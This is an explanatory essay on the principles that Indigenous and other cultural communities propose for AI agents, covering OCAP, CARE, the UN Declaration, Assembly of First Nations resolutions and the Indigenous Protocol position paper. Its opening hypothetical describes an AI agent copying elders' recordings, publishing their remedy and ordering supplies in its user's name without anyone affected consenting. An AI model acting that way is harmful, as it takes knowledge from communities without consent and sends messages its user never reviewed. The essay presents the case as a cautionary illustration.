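# Values and principles that cultural communities propose for AI agents

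## AI agents, mainstream principles and cultural communities

Governments, companies and international bodies have published hundreds of documents on how to design and use artificial intelligence (AI). Cultural communities have also written their own. A cultural community is a people, faith or other group that shares a way of life and has a recognised way of stating its values. Those that have written about AI include Māori, First Nations and several religions. In Canada, First Nations are Indigenous peoples other than Inuit and Métis; in Australia, the name is commonly used for Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander peoples. Philosophers working in African and East Asian traditions have made proposals too. Some of the proposals concern the values that an AI system should respect, and others concern who has the authority to decide whether the system may run at all, and on whose data.

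Both matter more once AI systems act for people as well as answer their questions. In a hypothetical case, a woman who sells skin creams online asks an AI agent to find a traditional plant remedy from her region and build a product around it. The agent searches the web and the archives she can access with her university login. It finds recordings that elders of a nearby Indigenous people made for their own language classes, in which they explain how to gather and prepare a certain plant. By evening, the agent has transcribed the recordings, put the recipe on a public product page that credits "ancient local wisdom", where anyone can copy it, and ordered forty kilos of the plant in an email signed with the seller's name. The seller approved the task and the payment, but the people whose knowledge the agent used did not approve any of it.

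Real projects handle this kind of knowledge differently. *AI must be built with Indigenous Knowledges, not against them* (Vidanaarachchi, Perera and colleagues, 2026) describes a project in California where researchers and the Amah Mutsun Tribal Band work as partners, using machine learning to map plants that matter to the tribe's cultural revival. The cream seller's agent did what its user asked and did not break into anything, but its action affected a group. If the group's members hold the remedy in common, one elder's consent would not have been enough.

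### What sets an agent apart from a chatbot

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps, using tools or accounts, with little supervision of each step. Usage of the term varies, and AI Singapore's *AISG AI Research Symposium 2025* (2025) records that panellists at a Singapore meeting on governing agents regarded the lack of a shared industry definition as a basic gap in the field.

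*Agency in Humans and AI* (Chai and Railton, 2025) treats agency as a matter of degree along seven dimensions. A system can be better or worse at representing its surroundings, pursuing goals, attaching expected values to possible actions, choosing among them, planning and monitoring itself, and learning when results differ from expectations. The seventh dimension is autonomy, the capacity to do all this without outside control. A robotic vacuum cleaner has a little of most of these. Current AI agents, typically built on large language models, have much more, though people still mostly set the end goal and the system works out the sub-goals and the plan. A driverless taxi would be useless if the passenger had to specify every turn, but its freedom to choose the turns also reduces human control over what it does on the way.

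A chatbot would have answered the seller's question with a few paragraphs about the plant and left her to decide what to do with them. She delegated those decisions to the agent, along with her login and the money to carry them out. The agent took dozens of steps that she never looked at, and the step that mattered to the elders, copying the recordings, looked much like the rest. It reached other people's data because her account had access to it. It also acted in her name, so the supplier received a message that seemed to come from her but that she had not read.

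Developers have a partial answer to this. At the Singapore meeting, Eunice Huang of Google described agents that work within a defined scope and ask for explicit permission before they open personal data or make a payment. That protects the user, but in the invented case the agent would have asked the seller for permission, not the elders. Using agents also makes it less clear who is responsible. The philosopher Jennifer Ang pointed out at the same meeting that people hand morally weighty decisions to systems that cannot bear responsibility, while the developers and users who can bear it are further removed from the outcome.

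### What the mainstream principle sets contain

The mainstream principle sets are the widely cited lists of AI principles from governments, international bodies and companies. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) made the best-known count of them. They collected 84 documents, coded each for the values it contained, and sorted those values into eleven groups.

| Principle | Documents (of 84) | Some of the terms counted under it |
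|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 73 | explainability, disclosure |
| Justice and fairness | 68 | equality, non-discrimination, inclusion |
| Non-maleficence | 60 | safety, security, prevention of harm |
| Responsibility | 60 | accountability, liability |
| Privacy | 47 | personal information |
| Beneficence | 41 | well-being, social good, common good |
| Freedom and autonomy | 34 | consent, choice, self-determination |
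| Trust | 28 | trust |
| Sustainability | 14 | environment, energy |
| Dignity | 13 | dignity |
| Solidarity | 6 | social security, cohesion |

No principle appeared in every document, and the five most common ones meant different things to different issuers. Sustainability and solidarity, near the bottom of the table, are close to the values that many communities put first, but only one document in six mentioned sustainability and one in fourteen mentioned solidarity.

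The list of issuers partly explains this. Private companies wrote 19 of the documents, government agencies 18, research institutions 9, intergovernmental bodies 8, and non-profits and professional associations 7 each. The United States and the United Kingdom together account for 34 of the 84 documents. No African or South American country had issued one of its own, and the list includes no Indigenous government or religious body.

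The low count for solidarity depends partly on how the coders sorted words, and the idea is somewhat less rare than the word. Jobin and colleagues put "common good" under beneficence and "inclusion" under justice. Thilo Hagendorff, in *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019), grouped solidarity with inclusion and social cohesion and found that group in 10 of 22 guidelines.

Nicholas Kluge Corrêa and colleagues repeated the exercise on a larger scale in *Worldwide AI Ethics* (2022), using 200 documents from 37 countries in five languages. They identified 17 principles, which do not include solidarity. Governments and companies wrote almost half of the documents, in equal shares, and academic institutions wrote an eighth. In a 2023 summary, Corrêa notes that the documents persistently fail to mention sustainability and labour rights. He also concedes that the sample favours the languages his team could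 read and covers only published guidelines. Such a count would leave out a people that states its law orally or in council.

Both reviews are now out of date. The newest review, *Ethics Without Teeth?* (2026), covers 54 declarations from 2017 to 2025, of which 45 are national and 9 come from bodies such as the G7 and the European Union. Environmental sustainability appears in 75 percent of its European declarations, more than 75 percent of the African ones and all of the Asian ones. Some of the rise since 2019 is probably real, but some must come from the method, because the sample leaves out company documents and a single coder grouped labels as different as "do no harm" and "resilience and sustainability" under two headings, societal and environmental well-being. The main result, 100 percent adoption of fairness, accountability, privacy and societal well-being, seems to count regions rather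 than documents, since by the review's own figures only half of the European declarations name privacy. The review excludes Australia because one country could not represent a continent in the regional comparison. This leaves out Oceania, where some of the most developed Indigenous positions on AI come from.

Two of the international texts recur throughout the debate. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly wealthy democracies, adopted its AI Principles in 2019 and revised them in May 2024. They have 47 adherents. The five values-based principles are:

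- well-being, and growth that is sustainable and shared widely
- respect for human rights and democracy, with fairness and privacy counted among them
- transparency and explainability
- robustness, security and safety
- accountability

The revision gave more attention to safety, privacy, intellectual property and the integrity of information, according to the OECD's *Evolving with innovation*. It also made environmental sustainability explicit, as *OECD Revises its AI principles in the Era of Generative AI Proliferation* notes. The OECD's definition of an AI system includes "different levels of autonomy", which makes it broad enough to cover agents, but none of the five headings deals with acting on someone else's behalf.

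The other text is the *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) from UNESCO, the United Nations' education, science and culture agency, whose 193 member states adopted it in November 2021. It is based on four values: human rights and dignity; the flourishing of the environment and ecosystems; diversity and inclusiveness; and life in peaceful, just and interconnected societies. It then sets out ten principles, including proportionality, fairness, privacy, human oversight and sustainability.

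Mainstream AI ethics addresses communities as well as individuals, as UNESCO's passage on interconnected societies shows. It says that every human "belongs to a greater whole" that thrives when its parts can thrive, and that living together requires an "organic, immediate, uncalculated bond of solidarity". UNESCO extends this connection to all living creatures and the natural environment, and holds that no phase of an AI system's life should harm or subordinate a human community. It also calls for respect, "where relevant", for Indigenous peoples' self-governance of their data. National texts sometimes use similar language. South Korea's human rights guidelines for AI, for example, include both solidarity and the common good of society, according to the Victorian Law Reform Commission's *Appendix* of international principles.

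UNESCO's Recommendation still has limits. It grounds dignity in the worth of "each individual human being" and lets groups define a good quality of life only if the definition violates no one's human rights. It values ecosystems partly because people and other living beings need them to enjoy the benefits of AI, which is quite different from treating a river as a relative. The Recommendation is also voluntary for states.

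It is also unclear whether such documents change what engineers build. *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics* (2025) repeats a 2019 judgment that there is little evidence they do. Critics say the documents don't resolve conflicts between their own principles, such as transparency and privacy, and that companies with commercial interests have weak reasons to follow voluntary guidance. If the critics are right, a community gains little by getting a sentence into one of these documents, which helps explain why several communities ask for decision rights instead.

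### Three kinds of source

Statements about what a community wants from AI come from adopted texts, scholars and surveys, and readers can easily mistake one kind for another.

An adopted text is one that a community's own institution has issued in its name. One example is the communiqué on AI from the Global Indigenous Data Alliance, an international network that works on Indigenous peoples' rights over data. *Indigenous AI*, a reading list from the University of Waikato in New Zealand, summarises the communiqué as a call for Indigenous leadership, transparency, ethical safeguards and impact assessment. A text like this shows what a body with some standing has committed to and can be held to, but not how many members agree with it or have heard of it. An international network also has a different mandate from the government of a single nation. Adopted texts tend to be general and seldom specify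 what an agent should do in a particular situation, such as when it finds a recording of an elder partway through a task.

Scholars can examine such cases in more depth. A philosopher who asks what Confucian ethics implies for a care robot can work through objections that a council would not have time for, and so show what the tradition's ideas can support. People who live by the tradition may not accept the conclusion, since the philosopher has no mandate from them and other scholars may read the same classics differently.

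Surveys reach people whom councils and professors did not consult. *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics*, for example, studies preferences for AI principles across cultures and contexts. Surveys can also reveal disagreements within a community that official texts understate. But if a questionnaire offers only mainstream principles, respondents can rank those principles but can't propose others. What most people prefer may also differ from what their own ethics requires of them.

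For example, participants at the meeting that AI Singapore hosted raised the case of caregiving robots whose design may conflict with filial piety, the duty of children to honour and care for their parents. If a poll found that most adult children in Singapore would gladly let an agent manage a parent's medicines, appointments and weekly phone call, a Confucian scholar could accept the result and still argue that a child cannot hand over the phone call. Neither the poll result nor the scholar's argument would be a position that a Confucian association had adopted.

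### How much research exists on Indigenous peoples and AI

Indigenous peoples have the largest body of proposals, but there is still little research on Indigenous peoples and AI. *Indigenous peoples and artificial intelligence* (Perera, Vidanaarachchi and colleagues, 2025), a systematic review in *Big Data & Society*, covers 53 studies published from 2012 to January 2023, about five a year worldwide. It sorts them into four overlapping groups: two on how AI can help promote Indigenous knowledge, one on the dangers of AI for Indigenous peoples, and one on how Indigenous knowledge could improve AI.

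In a later article, Vidanaarachchi and colleagues give examples of AI helping and harming Indigenous communities. A prototype app from Curtin University identifies Western Australian wildflowers and plays their names in the Noongar language. Aboriginal clinics in the same state are trying out AI-assisted screening for diabetic eye disease. Another eye-screening tool, trained only on data from Chinese clinics, produced many false positives among Aboriginal patients. In New Zealand, a child-protection algorithm referred Māori children far more often than actual cases justified.

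Better data might fix the eye-screening tool but would not address the paper's deeper concern, which is that developers harvest open data without free, prior and informed consent. A people gives this consent through its own institutions, before the action, without pressure and with full information. The paper calls for regulators to turn two Indigenous-led sets of data principles, OCAP and CARE, into binding law.

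The part of this literature most relevant to AI agents is also the thinnest. The systems in these examples recognise images, map plants or score risks; none holds a user's accounts and acts on the user's behalf. The review's January 2023 cut-off was also only weeks after ChatGPT's release, so it largely misses work on large language models. *Data colonialism and indigenous languages in AI* now reviews some of that work, examining projects for Irish, Māori, Guaraní and Inuktitut and how they handle control over the data. Perera and colleagues reviewed research articles, so their count does not show how many positions Indigenous institutions have adopted for themselves. The University of Waikato already lists a 2026 World Economic Forum text on agentic AI directly above the Global Indigenous Data Alliance's communiqué.

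## First Nations claims to authority over data and consent

In several positions on AI, First Nations organisations in Canada consider first who had the authority to permit a system, and only later whether it is accurate or fair. On this view, a company that trains a translation model on recordings it had no right to use has done something wrong, and improving the model does not repair it. Similarly, a surgeon who operates without consent wrongs the patient even if the operation succeeds.

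Authority over data about a people is collective. Suppose that 300 of the 400 members of a First Nation agree to let a company analyse their clinic records. The company can now estimate how common diabetes is in the whole community, and an insurer or a ministry could use that estimate in ways that affect the 100 people who refused. Even a careful individual consent process can't prevent this. Knowledge of a language or a plant remedy is even harder to divide among individuals, because each person who has it learned it from others. Somebody has to decide for the group, and the group's own institutions have a better claim to do so than a university archive or a software company.

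### The UN Declaration and consent

The legal argument starts from the Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, which the General Assembly adopted by resolution (United Nations, 2007). Under Article 3, Indigenous peoples have the right to self-determination, which means they freely determine their political status and pursue their own economic, social and cultural development. Under Article 31, they have the right to control and protect their cultural heritage, their traditional knowledge, and their intellectual property in both. The article's examples include medicines, knowledge of plants and animals, and oral traditions. The elders' recordings in the skin cream case involve all of these.

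Neither article mentions data. Article 31 extends easily to recordings, stories and designs, but a clinic's blood tests or a child's welfare file are not heritage in the ordinary sense. For those records, First Nations have to rely on Article 3 and argue that a people can hardly govern itself if outsiders hold the information about its members and decide who sees it. The Assembly of First Nations (AFN), a national advocacy organisation that takes its mandates from chiefs, reasons this way about data governance. Its *Implementation of the First Nations Data Governance Strategy* (2025) opens by citing Article 3 and four other articles as the basis for self-determination.

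A General Assembly declaration does not bind states as a treaty does, but Canada has given this one some force in domestic law. Under Canada's *United Nations Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples Act*, the government must take all measures necessary to make Canadian laws consistent with the declaration.

The UN Human Rights Council's *Study of the Expert Mechanism on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples* notes that free, prior and informed consent appears in several of the Declaration's provisions. This standard is difficult to apply to AI agents. "Prior" means that consent must come before the agent copies anything, but an agent can copy an archive in a minute and a council may meet once a month. Either the agent has to wait, or its user has to get consent before assigning the task. "Free" means that a band office that ignores an automated email has not consented.

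The requirement that consent be informed is probably the hardest to meet. An agent chooses its steps as it goes, so the cream seller did not know what it would do with the elders' recordings and could not have told them. An honest request for consent would have to set the uses in advance, and the operator would then have to limit the agent to those uses.

### OCAP, element by element

OCAP stands for ownership, control, access and possession. First Nations people running a national health survey drew up the first version in the late 1990s, and the First Nations Information Governance Centre now looks after it. OCAP is much older than AI agents, so any application to them is an inference.

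*Ownership* means that a First Nation collectively owns information about itself, much as a person owns their personal information. This claim under OCAP has no end date and doesn't depend on who made a recording, unlike copyright, which usually belongs to the maker and expires. Someone building an agent therefore can't rely on an archive's permission alone, or on an expired copyright.

*Control* covers every stage, from the decision to collect data to what happens to the results. An agent can pass through all of these stages in one run, as it searches, transcribes, summarises and publishes. A Nation might allow the search but refuse publication, so a single check at login would not be enough.

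*Access* means that First Nations should be able to get data about themselves wherever it is held, and that they decide who else may see it. An operator would have to log what its agent read so that it could tell a Nation what the agent had taken and hand over a copy.

*Possession* means physical custody of the data. It protects the other three principles, because an outside party that holds the files can ignore the owner. Most agents don't fit this principle well, because they send what they read to a model in a company's data centre and may keep notes for later tasks. To comply fully, a developer could run the model on machines the Nation controls, or let the agent query the Nation's system and receive only the answers the Nation has agreed to release.

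Not every First Nation has its own servers. A Government of Canada (2019) report on geospatial data lists the lack of digital infrastructure among the points where OCAP and open government licences conflict. Buying servers would not settle the matter. *Beneath the cloud, the land* (Hogan-Stacey, 2026) argues that First Nations digital sovereignty is about more than technical infrastructure.

Infoxchange's *A Guide to First Nations Data Sovereignty (ID-SOV)* (2025) uses the Information Governance Centre's definition of First Nations data, which covers information in any format that is about First Nations peoples, or may affect them, individually or collectively. Read literally, this could include house prices in a town beside a reserve. No agent could ask permission for everything that "may affect" a people, so developers will need Nations to mark the material that matters most to them.

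### CARE and the rules for open data

The Global Indigenous Data Alliance published the CARE principles in 2019 for use in any country. They are more general than OCAP and give more attention to how a people benefits from the use of its data.

| Element | Meaning | What someone building or running an agent would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Collective benefit | Indigenous peoples gain from the use of data about them | Work out what the people gains from the task, apart from the user's own gain |
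| Authority to control | A people's own bodies decide how others use its data | Find the body that decides, and make the agent stop if it has not agreed |
| Responsibility | Those who use the data answer to the people for it, and support its skills and languages | Name a person who answers for the agent, report what it did, and help the people run such tools itself |
| Ethics | The people's rights and well-being come first at every stage, including later uses | Consider harm to the people as well as to the user, and rule out reuse that nobody agreed to, such as training a new model |

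The Global Indigenous Data Alliance wrote CARE to complement FAIR, a 2016 set of rules for making scientific data findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. Unlike FAIR, which concerns the data themselves, CARE concerns the people they relate to and the purposes they serve, according to the alliance's 2025 communiqué, *CARE Directs Us Home*.

A good FAIR archive would have given the elders' recordings a permanent address, a standard file format and a clear licence, each of which would have made the agent's job easier. FAIR was designed to let software find and use data with little human help, so an AI agent is close to the ideal FAIR user. The alliance does not oppose open data as such, but it advises starting with CARE, so that the people concerned decide how open the data should be before anyone makes the data easy to find.

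In the communiqué, which is separate from its text on AI, the alliance mainly argues that each people's own rules take precedence over CARE. Where a people has written standards for its data, outsiders should follow them, because this makes outsiders accountable to specific rights-holders rather than to a general idea of Indigenous interests. A people without such standards can use CARE as a starting point. The alliance calls CARE a minimum standard for all Indigenous data, including data that outsiders collected years ago. It also lists local texts to consult, including OCAP, Māori data governance models, the Karuk Tribe's policy on research projects and a set of Sámi principles.

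Building the CARE principles into an agent as a single worldwide checklist would misuse them. The agent would have to work out which people a recording comes from and then look up that people's rules, but many archives label their holdings too poorly for that. When a recording is labeled only "Indigenous, western Canada", the safe course is for the agent not to use the recording and to ask a person.

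The Global Indigenous Data Alliance has since begun to work on AI directly. Participants at a 2025 conference on Indigenous data sovereignty saw a growing need for Indigenous protocols for new technologies. The alliance's *GIDA IDSov and AI workshop* followed in Texcoco, Mexico, from 25 to 27 February 2026. The organisers planned seven working sessions and a final one on putting the results into practice. They invited Māori, Pacific, Australian, United States, Sámi, Inuit, First Nations and Métis networks, as well as scholars and activists from Latin America and Africa. The announcement describes the meeting's aims but no agreed protocol.

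### What the chiefs resolved in December 2025

In an August 2025 statement, National Chief Cindy Woodhouse Nepinak of the Assembly of First Nations (AFN) called on governments to treat First Nations as full and equal partners in deciding how AI tools are designed, governed and used (AFN, 2025). The chiefs gave the AFN a mandate on 3 December, when they adopted by consensus Resolution 45/2025, *Support for a First Nations Approach to Artificial Intelligence* (AFN, 2025).

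The Assembly of First Nations holds two assemblies a year, where elected chiefs or their proxies direct it through resolutions, according to its *Annual Report 2025–2026* (2026). A resolution carries more authority than an expert's paper, but it is not law and does not replace the decisions of individual First Nations. Resolution 45/2025 confirms that a national strategy should not hinder regional or local approaches to AI.

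The chiefs credited AI with breakthroughs in medical research and cultural preservation, and they asked for dedicated federal money for First Nations-led language projects that use it. But they objected to some researchers who had taken First Nations knowledge for profit and given little back, and to others who had used data without authorisation to make products that misrepresent First Nations languages. They also worried about the water and electricity that data centres use. They noted that the AFN had no seat on the federal AI task force, and that the Council of Europe's AI convention, which Canada had signed, does not address Indigenous rights.

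They called on the AFN to send the federal government a policy, developed by First Nations and in line with OCAP, with strict regulations to:

- ensure transparency about how any AI is created and operated
- guarantee compensation to First Nations for the use of their data and knowledge
- promote the responsible sharing of First Nations knowledge and culture
- secure data and digital sovereignty

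Compensation would be difficult to calculate. If a company trained the underlying model on millions of hours of audio that included only a few hours of a language, nobody can say what those few hours contributed. The use can be priced more easily when an agent draws on one Nation's recordings to make one product. The chiefs gave no formula for compensation. A licence fee agreed before training would avoid the calculation and fit better with prior consent.

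The clause on public services is the most relevant to AI agents. The chiefs want the federal government to obtain the free, prior and informed consent of any First Nations that may be affected before it uses AI to make services more efficient. Their examples are access to information requests, Jordan's Principle and the Non-Insured Health Benefits programme, which pays for things such as medicines and dental care. Under Jordan's Principle, a First Nations child should get a needed public service promptly, and governments settle afterwards which of them pays.

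Suppose the department that handles these requests used an agent to read doctors' letters, follow up on missing forms and recommend a decision. The agent might well be faster than the current process, but it might also turn down unusual cases that a caseworker would have understood, and families would find it hard to tell why. The chiefs want First Nations to judge that risk before the department starts using the agent.

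Canada has more than 600 First Nations, and the clause leaves unclear whether one Nation's refusal would stop the agent everywhere or only for that Nation's members. Limiting the refusal to that Nation's members seems more workable and fits better with the chiefs' respect for local decisions, since otherwise any Nation could veto a service that all the others wanted.

The resolution directs an AFN chiefs' committee to develop a national strategy on AI and First Nations data by December 2026. The AFN does not appear to have published one by early that month. The Assembly of First Nations' *AFN Annual General Assembly* (2026), a bulletin on the July meeting, records that chiefs passed 38 of 58 resolutions but does not mention an AI strategy. The Assembly of First Nations' *On Time Draft Resolutions Package AGA 2026* (2026) included another draft resolution on AI, covering the environment, sovereignty,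 knowledge systems and data, but the bulletin does not record whether it passed. Baxter's *5 things you need to know about Canada's new AI strategy* (2026) reported that the federal government published its own AI strategy on 4 June.

### The Quebec-Labrador position

The Assembly of First Nations Quebec-Labrador (AFNQL) represents 43 First Nations. In their resolution, the national chiefs noted that it had adopted a regional position on AI and digital ethics earlier in 2025. They listed its themes as transparency, risk mitigation, benefit sharing, the promotion of First Nations knowledge and culture, digital sovereignty, authorisation, accountability and democratic participation.

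*The Digital Territory of First Nations Quebec-Labrador*, by Gentelet and Gros-Louis McHugh, presents guidelines that reflect the shared views of a multidisciplinary working group. The FNQLHSSC, the regional First Nations health and social services commission, describes them as tools that people may use or adapt, and stresses that nobody is imposing them. The AFNQL has endorsed the position, but no First Nation or company has to follow it.

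The working group took its guidelines from research ethics, where First Nations in the region already had some success. A university team that wants to record elders would normally explain its purpose, negotiate with the community and agree on what happens to the results. The cream seller's agent collected recordings, analysed them and published the findings in an afternoon, without any ethics review. The research model fits agents quite well because this was in effect a small research project. But the model depends on researchers knowing that they are doing research, and the seller didn't realise she was, because she thought she was developing a skin cream.

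In *Our mandates*, the AFNQL also seeks a requirement to obtain consent, rather than just a duty to consult, for projects that affect First Nations territory. A regional session on Bill C-5, an economic bill, helps explain why, although it did not concern AI. Federal officials could have called the session a consultation, but it did not amount to consent. According to the AFNQL's *Political Activity Report 2025-2026* (2026), the officials did not take up its offer to help organise the session, and only two of the 43 First Nations were represented when it took place in November 2025.

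### Reciprocity and language technology

Victoria Pruden, president of the Métis National Council, argued for reciprocity in the Canadian magazine Policy Options in January 2026. Her article is an elected leader's argument, not a text the council adopted. Pruden describes Métis knowledge as sacred and often oral, with responsibilities that an AI system can't honour by repeating the words. For her, reciprocity means asking permission, honouring consent, giving something back and maintaining the relationship. She wants it to apply at every stage of AI development, under rules that Métis help write.

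Pruden's view adds to OCAP a duty to keep up a relationship with the Nation. If a company got a Nation's signature, paid the fee, stored the data correctly and never spoke to anyone there again, Pruden would still consider that extraction. An agent that finishes its task and closes the session has no relationship to keep up, so the duty would have to fall on the company or person who runs it. As an example of a tool that Indigenous people are making themselves, Pruden cites wâsikan kisewâtisiwin, which the Métis entrepreneur Shani Gwin and her team are building to help non-Indigenous writers notice bias and correct errors about Indigenous peoples.

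The most concrete complaints are about language technology. The First Peoples' Cultural Council (a public corporation that supports First Nations languages in British Columbia), the non-profit Endangered Languages Project and the researcher Aidan Pine set them out in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) for Indigenous Language Revitalization* in June 2026. They write as practitioners and engineers, not on behalf of a First Nations government.

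In the main case that Pine and the two organisations describe, Meta built text-to-speech systems for four Indigenous languages in Canada from recordings it had scraped from another organisation's website, apparently against that organisation's terms of use. It released the models without the speakers' knowledge or permission. They add that large companies often publish such models under open licences, so anyone can reuse them and no community can withdraw them. Some communities fear that people will use AI tools to imitate the voices of members who have died.

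Errors are also more harmful in a small language. Online sellers have offered AI-generated vocabulary books full of false information under invented authors' names. An English reader can check such a book against thousands of others, but a learner whose language has six elderly speakers may learn the wrong word and teach it to a child. The two organisations also warn that a company might demonstrate its tool in English without explaining that, in their judgement, almost no AI technology can yet match that quality in any Indigenous language.

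They recommend that the community own both the data and the models, and that consent be "continued" as well as free, prior and informed. A developer would ask the community again before releasing a model, the training data or any synthetic speech. Continued consent suits agents better than one-time consent, because operators can add tools to an agent long after a community agreed to its use.

### Members who disagree, and services people need

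Collective authority can conflict with what individual members want. A fluent speaker may want to lend her voice to a language app that her council opposes. A mother waiting for her son's wheelchair may not care whether software or a caseworker reads the request, as long as something happens this week, but under the chiefs' resolution her Nation could refuse the software.

The UN Declaration protects individuals as well as peoples. Its preamble affirms that Indigenous individuals are entitled to all human rights without discrimination, and Article 1 covers rights held "as a collective or as individuals". A council therefore can't use the Declaration to argue that its members have no rights of their own. But these provisions don't settle which right should prevail when a member and her council disagree about data.

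In the speaker's case, the usual reply is that some of what she wants to share is not hers alone. Pine and the two organisations want communities to ask companies ten questions, including how the company checks that a speaker has the authority to share information that belongs to the community. The reply works well for a ceremonial story but much less well for the sound of her own voice. Supporters of collective control can also point out that without it, individuals have seldom had a choice either, as when Meta asked neither the communities nor the speakers.

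First Nations already run some useful AI services under their own control. On the coast of British Columbia, the Heiltsuk and other First Nations use an AI system called SalmonVision to count salmon in images and decide during the season how many fish they can take. UBC Indigenous Initiatives' *AI Reflections* (2025) reports that its data are much more accurate than the federal government's pre-season estimates. Another option is small language models, and the Indigenous Data Alliance's webinar *It's Never Going To Be A Non-Issue* (2026) covers ones that run offline or learn only from data that a community controls. *How Indigenous technologists are building data sovereignty into AI* (Nichols, 2026) describes a July gathering in Montreal where technologists explored how to build AI without extracting data.

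These replies are convincing where a Nation wants the tool, but they do not help the mother whose Nation has refused one. Consent means little without the power to refuse, so anyone who holds this position has to accept that some people will sometimes wait longer for a service. The government could reduce these delays by keeping enough caseworkers to handle those requests just as quickly. Another option is to let a family choose the software for its own request, while the Nation decides whether anyone may reuse the records, for example to train a new model. The chiefs' resolution provides for neither option, but their national strategy could.

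## Indigenous accounts of AI as part of relations with kin and land

Under OCAP and the chiefs' resolution, a First Nation decides whether an AI system may run. A group of Indigenous artists, scholars and engineers treats AI as part of a web of relations in which each member has duties to the others. They have asked what people and an AI system owe each other once it is running, and what both owe the land that supplied its metals, water and power.

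### The argument in *Making Kin with the Machines*

The best-known statement of this view is *Making Kin with the Machines* (Lewis, Arista and colleagues, 2018), a reply to a manifesto by Joi Ito, then director of the MIT Media Lab. Ito had written that everything is connected, but he also praised design guidelines built around human well-being, and Lewis and colleagues thought he was still putting humans at the centre. They proposed a wider "circle of relationships" that includes AI, robot dogs and the small programs that run in the background on a network. They wrote that people should treat all of these with respect and give as well as take.

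The proposal draws on traditions in which kinship already extends beyond humans. Noelani Arista, a Hawaiian historian, tells the story of Hāloa, a stillborn child whose parents buried him in the earth. Kalo (taro), the Hawaiian people's main food, grew from his body. His younger brother, also named Hāloa, tended the plant, and it fed the generations that followed. Hawaiians still avoid arguing at meals with poi, which is made from taro. Arista wants the same balance, *pono*, in relations with AI. She objects that developers now imagine AI as a tool or slave that adds to their own *mana* (power and standing), and she expects this to damage relations among people too.

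The Plains Cree artist Archer Pechawis begins with Cree grammar, which classes everything as animate or inanimate in ways an English speaker would not expect. A record player is animate but a radio is inanimate, and certain toys become animate when a child plays with them. Both animate and inanimate things belong to *wahkohtowin*, the circle of kinship.

In the Lakota artist Suzanne Kite's account, an AI system, like a stone, does not have to pass a test of intelligence to be a relative. In Lakota cosmology as she describes it, stones are ancestors who know things and want to help, and humans cannot create spirits. A programmer therefore cannot put a spirit into a machine, though the machine may already contain one. Pechawis, by contrast, writes partly about future machines that are conscious.

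When AI is treated as kin, most of the duties fall on people. Lewis and colleagues quote the Dakota philosopher Vine Deloria Jr., for whom respect means self-discipline in how humans act towards other forms of life, and an effort to reach agreements with them. Kite describes the *huŋká*, the Lakota ceremony for making someone a relative. According to an early ethnographer, a person who wanted to go through it was expected to give away all his possessions. Nobody proposes this as a condition for using software, but the ceremony shows how much a person may have to give up when asking for a new relationship.

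Pechawis worries about anonymous systems that carry out the plans of governments and companies, guided by the same values that fostered genocide against Indigenous people. Such a system could be dangerous even if it does exactly what its owner wants. He does not fear a rogue superintelligence that destroys humanity. He would like Indigenous people to build AI themselves, but he notes that they make up about 5 percent of Canada's population and 2 percent of the United States', so at best they would produce a tiny share of the world's AI.

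### The seven guidelines of the 2020 position paper

The essay was one starting point for two workshops on the Hawaiian island of Oʻahu in 2019. Thirty-five people from New Zealand, Australia, North America and the Pacific, most of them Indigenous, accepted invitations. The workshops led to the Indigenous Protocol and Artificial Intelligence Working Group's *Indigenous Protocol and Artificial Intelligence Position Paper* (2020), which contains design guidelines, essays, artworks, software prototypes and poems.

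Its contributors say that there is no single Indigenous perspective and that none of them speaks for their own community. They labelled the guidelines version 1 and expected particular nations to change them. The organisers invited people for their professional interest in culture and digital technology, so anyone who wanted nothing to do with AI was unlikely to have taken part.

In Indigenous usage, a protocol is a set of customary rules for starting and maintaining a relationship with people, animals, rocks or wind. The working group argues that developers who believe they are building a product are really building a relationship that they have to look after. Its seven guidelines, listed in no order of importance, predate current AI agents, as OCAP does.

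The principle of *locality* is that developers should design a system in partnership with a specific community, so that it can help care for that community. A general-purpose agent sold worldwide fits this principle poorly. Its maker could let each people supply its own rules, which the agent would load whenever a task involved that people's land or language. The cream seller's agent might then have followed different rules from one valley to the next.

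The guideline on *relationality and reciprocity* makes it a main goal of design to encode how humans and non-humans depend on each other. The seller's agent ordered forty kilos of a plant as if it came from a warehouse. An agent built on this guideline would need information about how much of the plant grows in the area, when people gather it and which animals eat it. It would also have to ask the seller what she would give back. Under the guideline, AI systems are part of the circle of relationships, but each community decides their place in it, which presumably means that a community may give them no place.

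The guideline *Responsibility, relevance and accountability* would have an agent put the community first, whereas a commercial agent serves the account holder within limits that the developer sets. It covers only systems developed by, with or for Indigenous communities, so it would not have helped the elders in the skin cream case. A community-run clinic could apply it by having its agent take a ministry's request for patient figures to the community's board before answering.

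Under the fourth guideline, developers should *base governance on Indigenous protocols*. An agent's permissions are usually a list of files, accounts and spending limits. A protocol can be more specific. For example, it may allow only one family to tell a story, and only in winter. The guideline also mentions the rights of AI entities but does not list any.

Developers are also asked to *recognise the cultural nature of all computational technology*, starting with their own assumptions. Many of these are hidden in an agent's definition of a finished task. For the seller's agent, the task was finished when the product page went live, and finishing by evening counted as good work. A designer from a culture where people earn some knowledge over years might have made the task end with a request to visit the elders.

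The sixth guideline applies *ethical design to the extended stack*, meaning every layer of hardware and software, from extracting the materials to returning them to the earth. An agent typically calls its model many times for one task, which increases its energy use. A designer who followed this guideline would have to ask whether a task needs an agent.

The last guideline, *data sovereignty*, overlaps with OCAP and CARE, but it also calls for a fundamental review of the concepts of ownership and property, which come from non-Indigenous law. Some workshop participants said that they did not own the data and preferred to speak of guardianship. Unlike an owner, a guardian cannot sell a recording outright and can only pass it on with the duties attached, so the cream seller would still have had those duties however much she paid.

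The working group offers the Anishinaabe *skabe*, an unobtrusive but respected helper at a ceremony, as a middle way between AI as slave and AI as tyrant. The role suits AI agents especially well. Like an agent, a *skabe* acts for others, but a good helper also knows what the ceremony is for and presumably would not do something harmful just because one guest asked.

In five days, an all-Indigenous team from the group built Hua Kiʻi, a prototype app that recognises objects and gives their Hawaiian names. The team had to rely on software designed around other languages and on digital dictionaries with errors from the colonial period. One of its engineers, Michael Running Wolf, wrote a short story about a sovereign Hawaiʻi in which all visitors must use an AI guide. In the story, the state penalises most public use of languages other than Hawaiian and scores people on respectful behaviour.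 The story shows how an agent that follows a community's values could still treat the people it monitors harshly.

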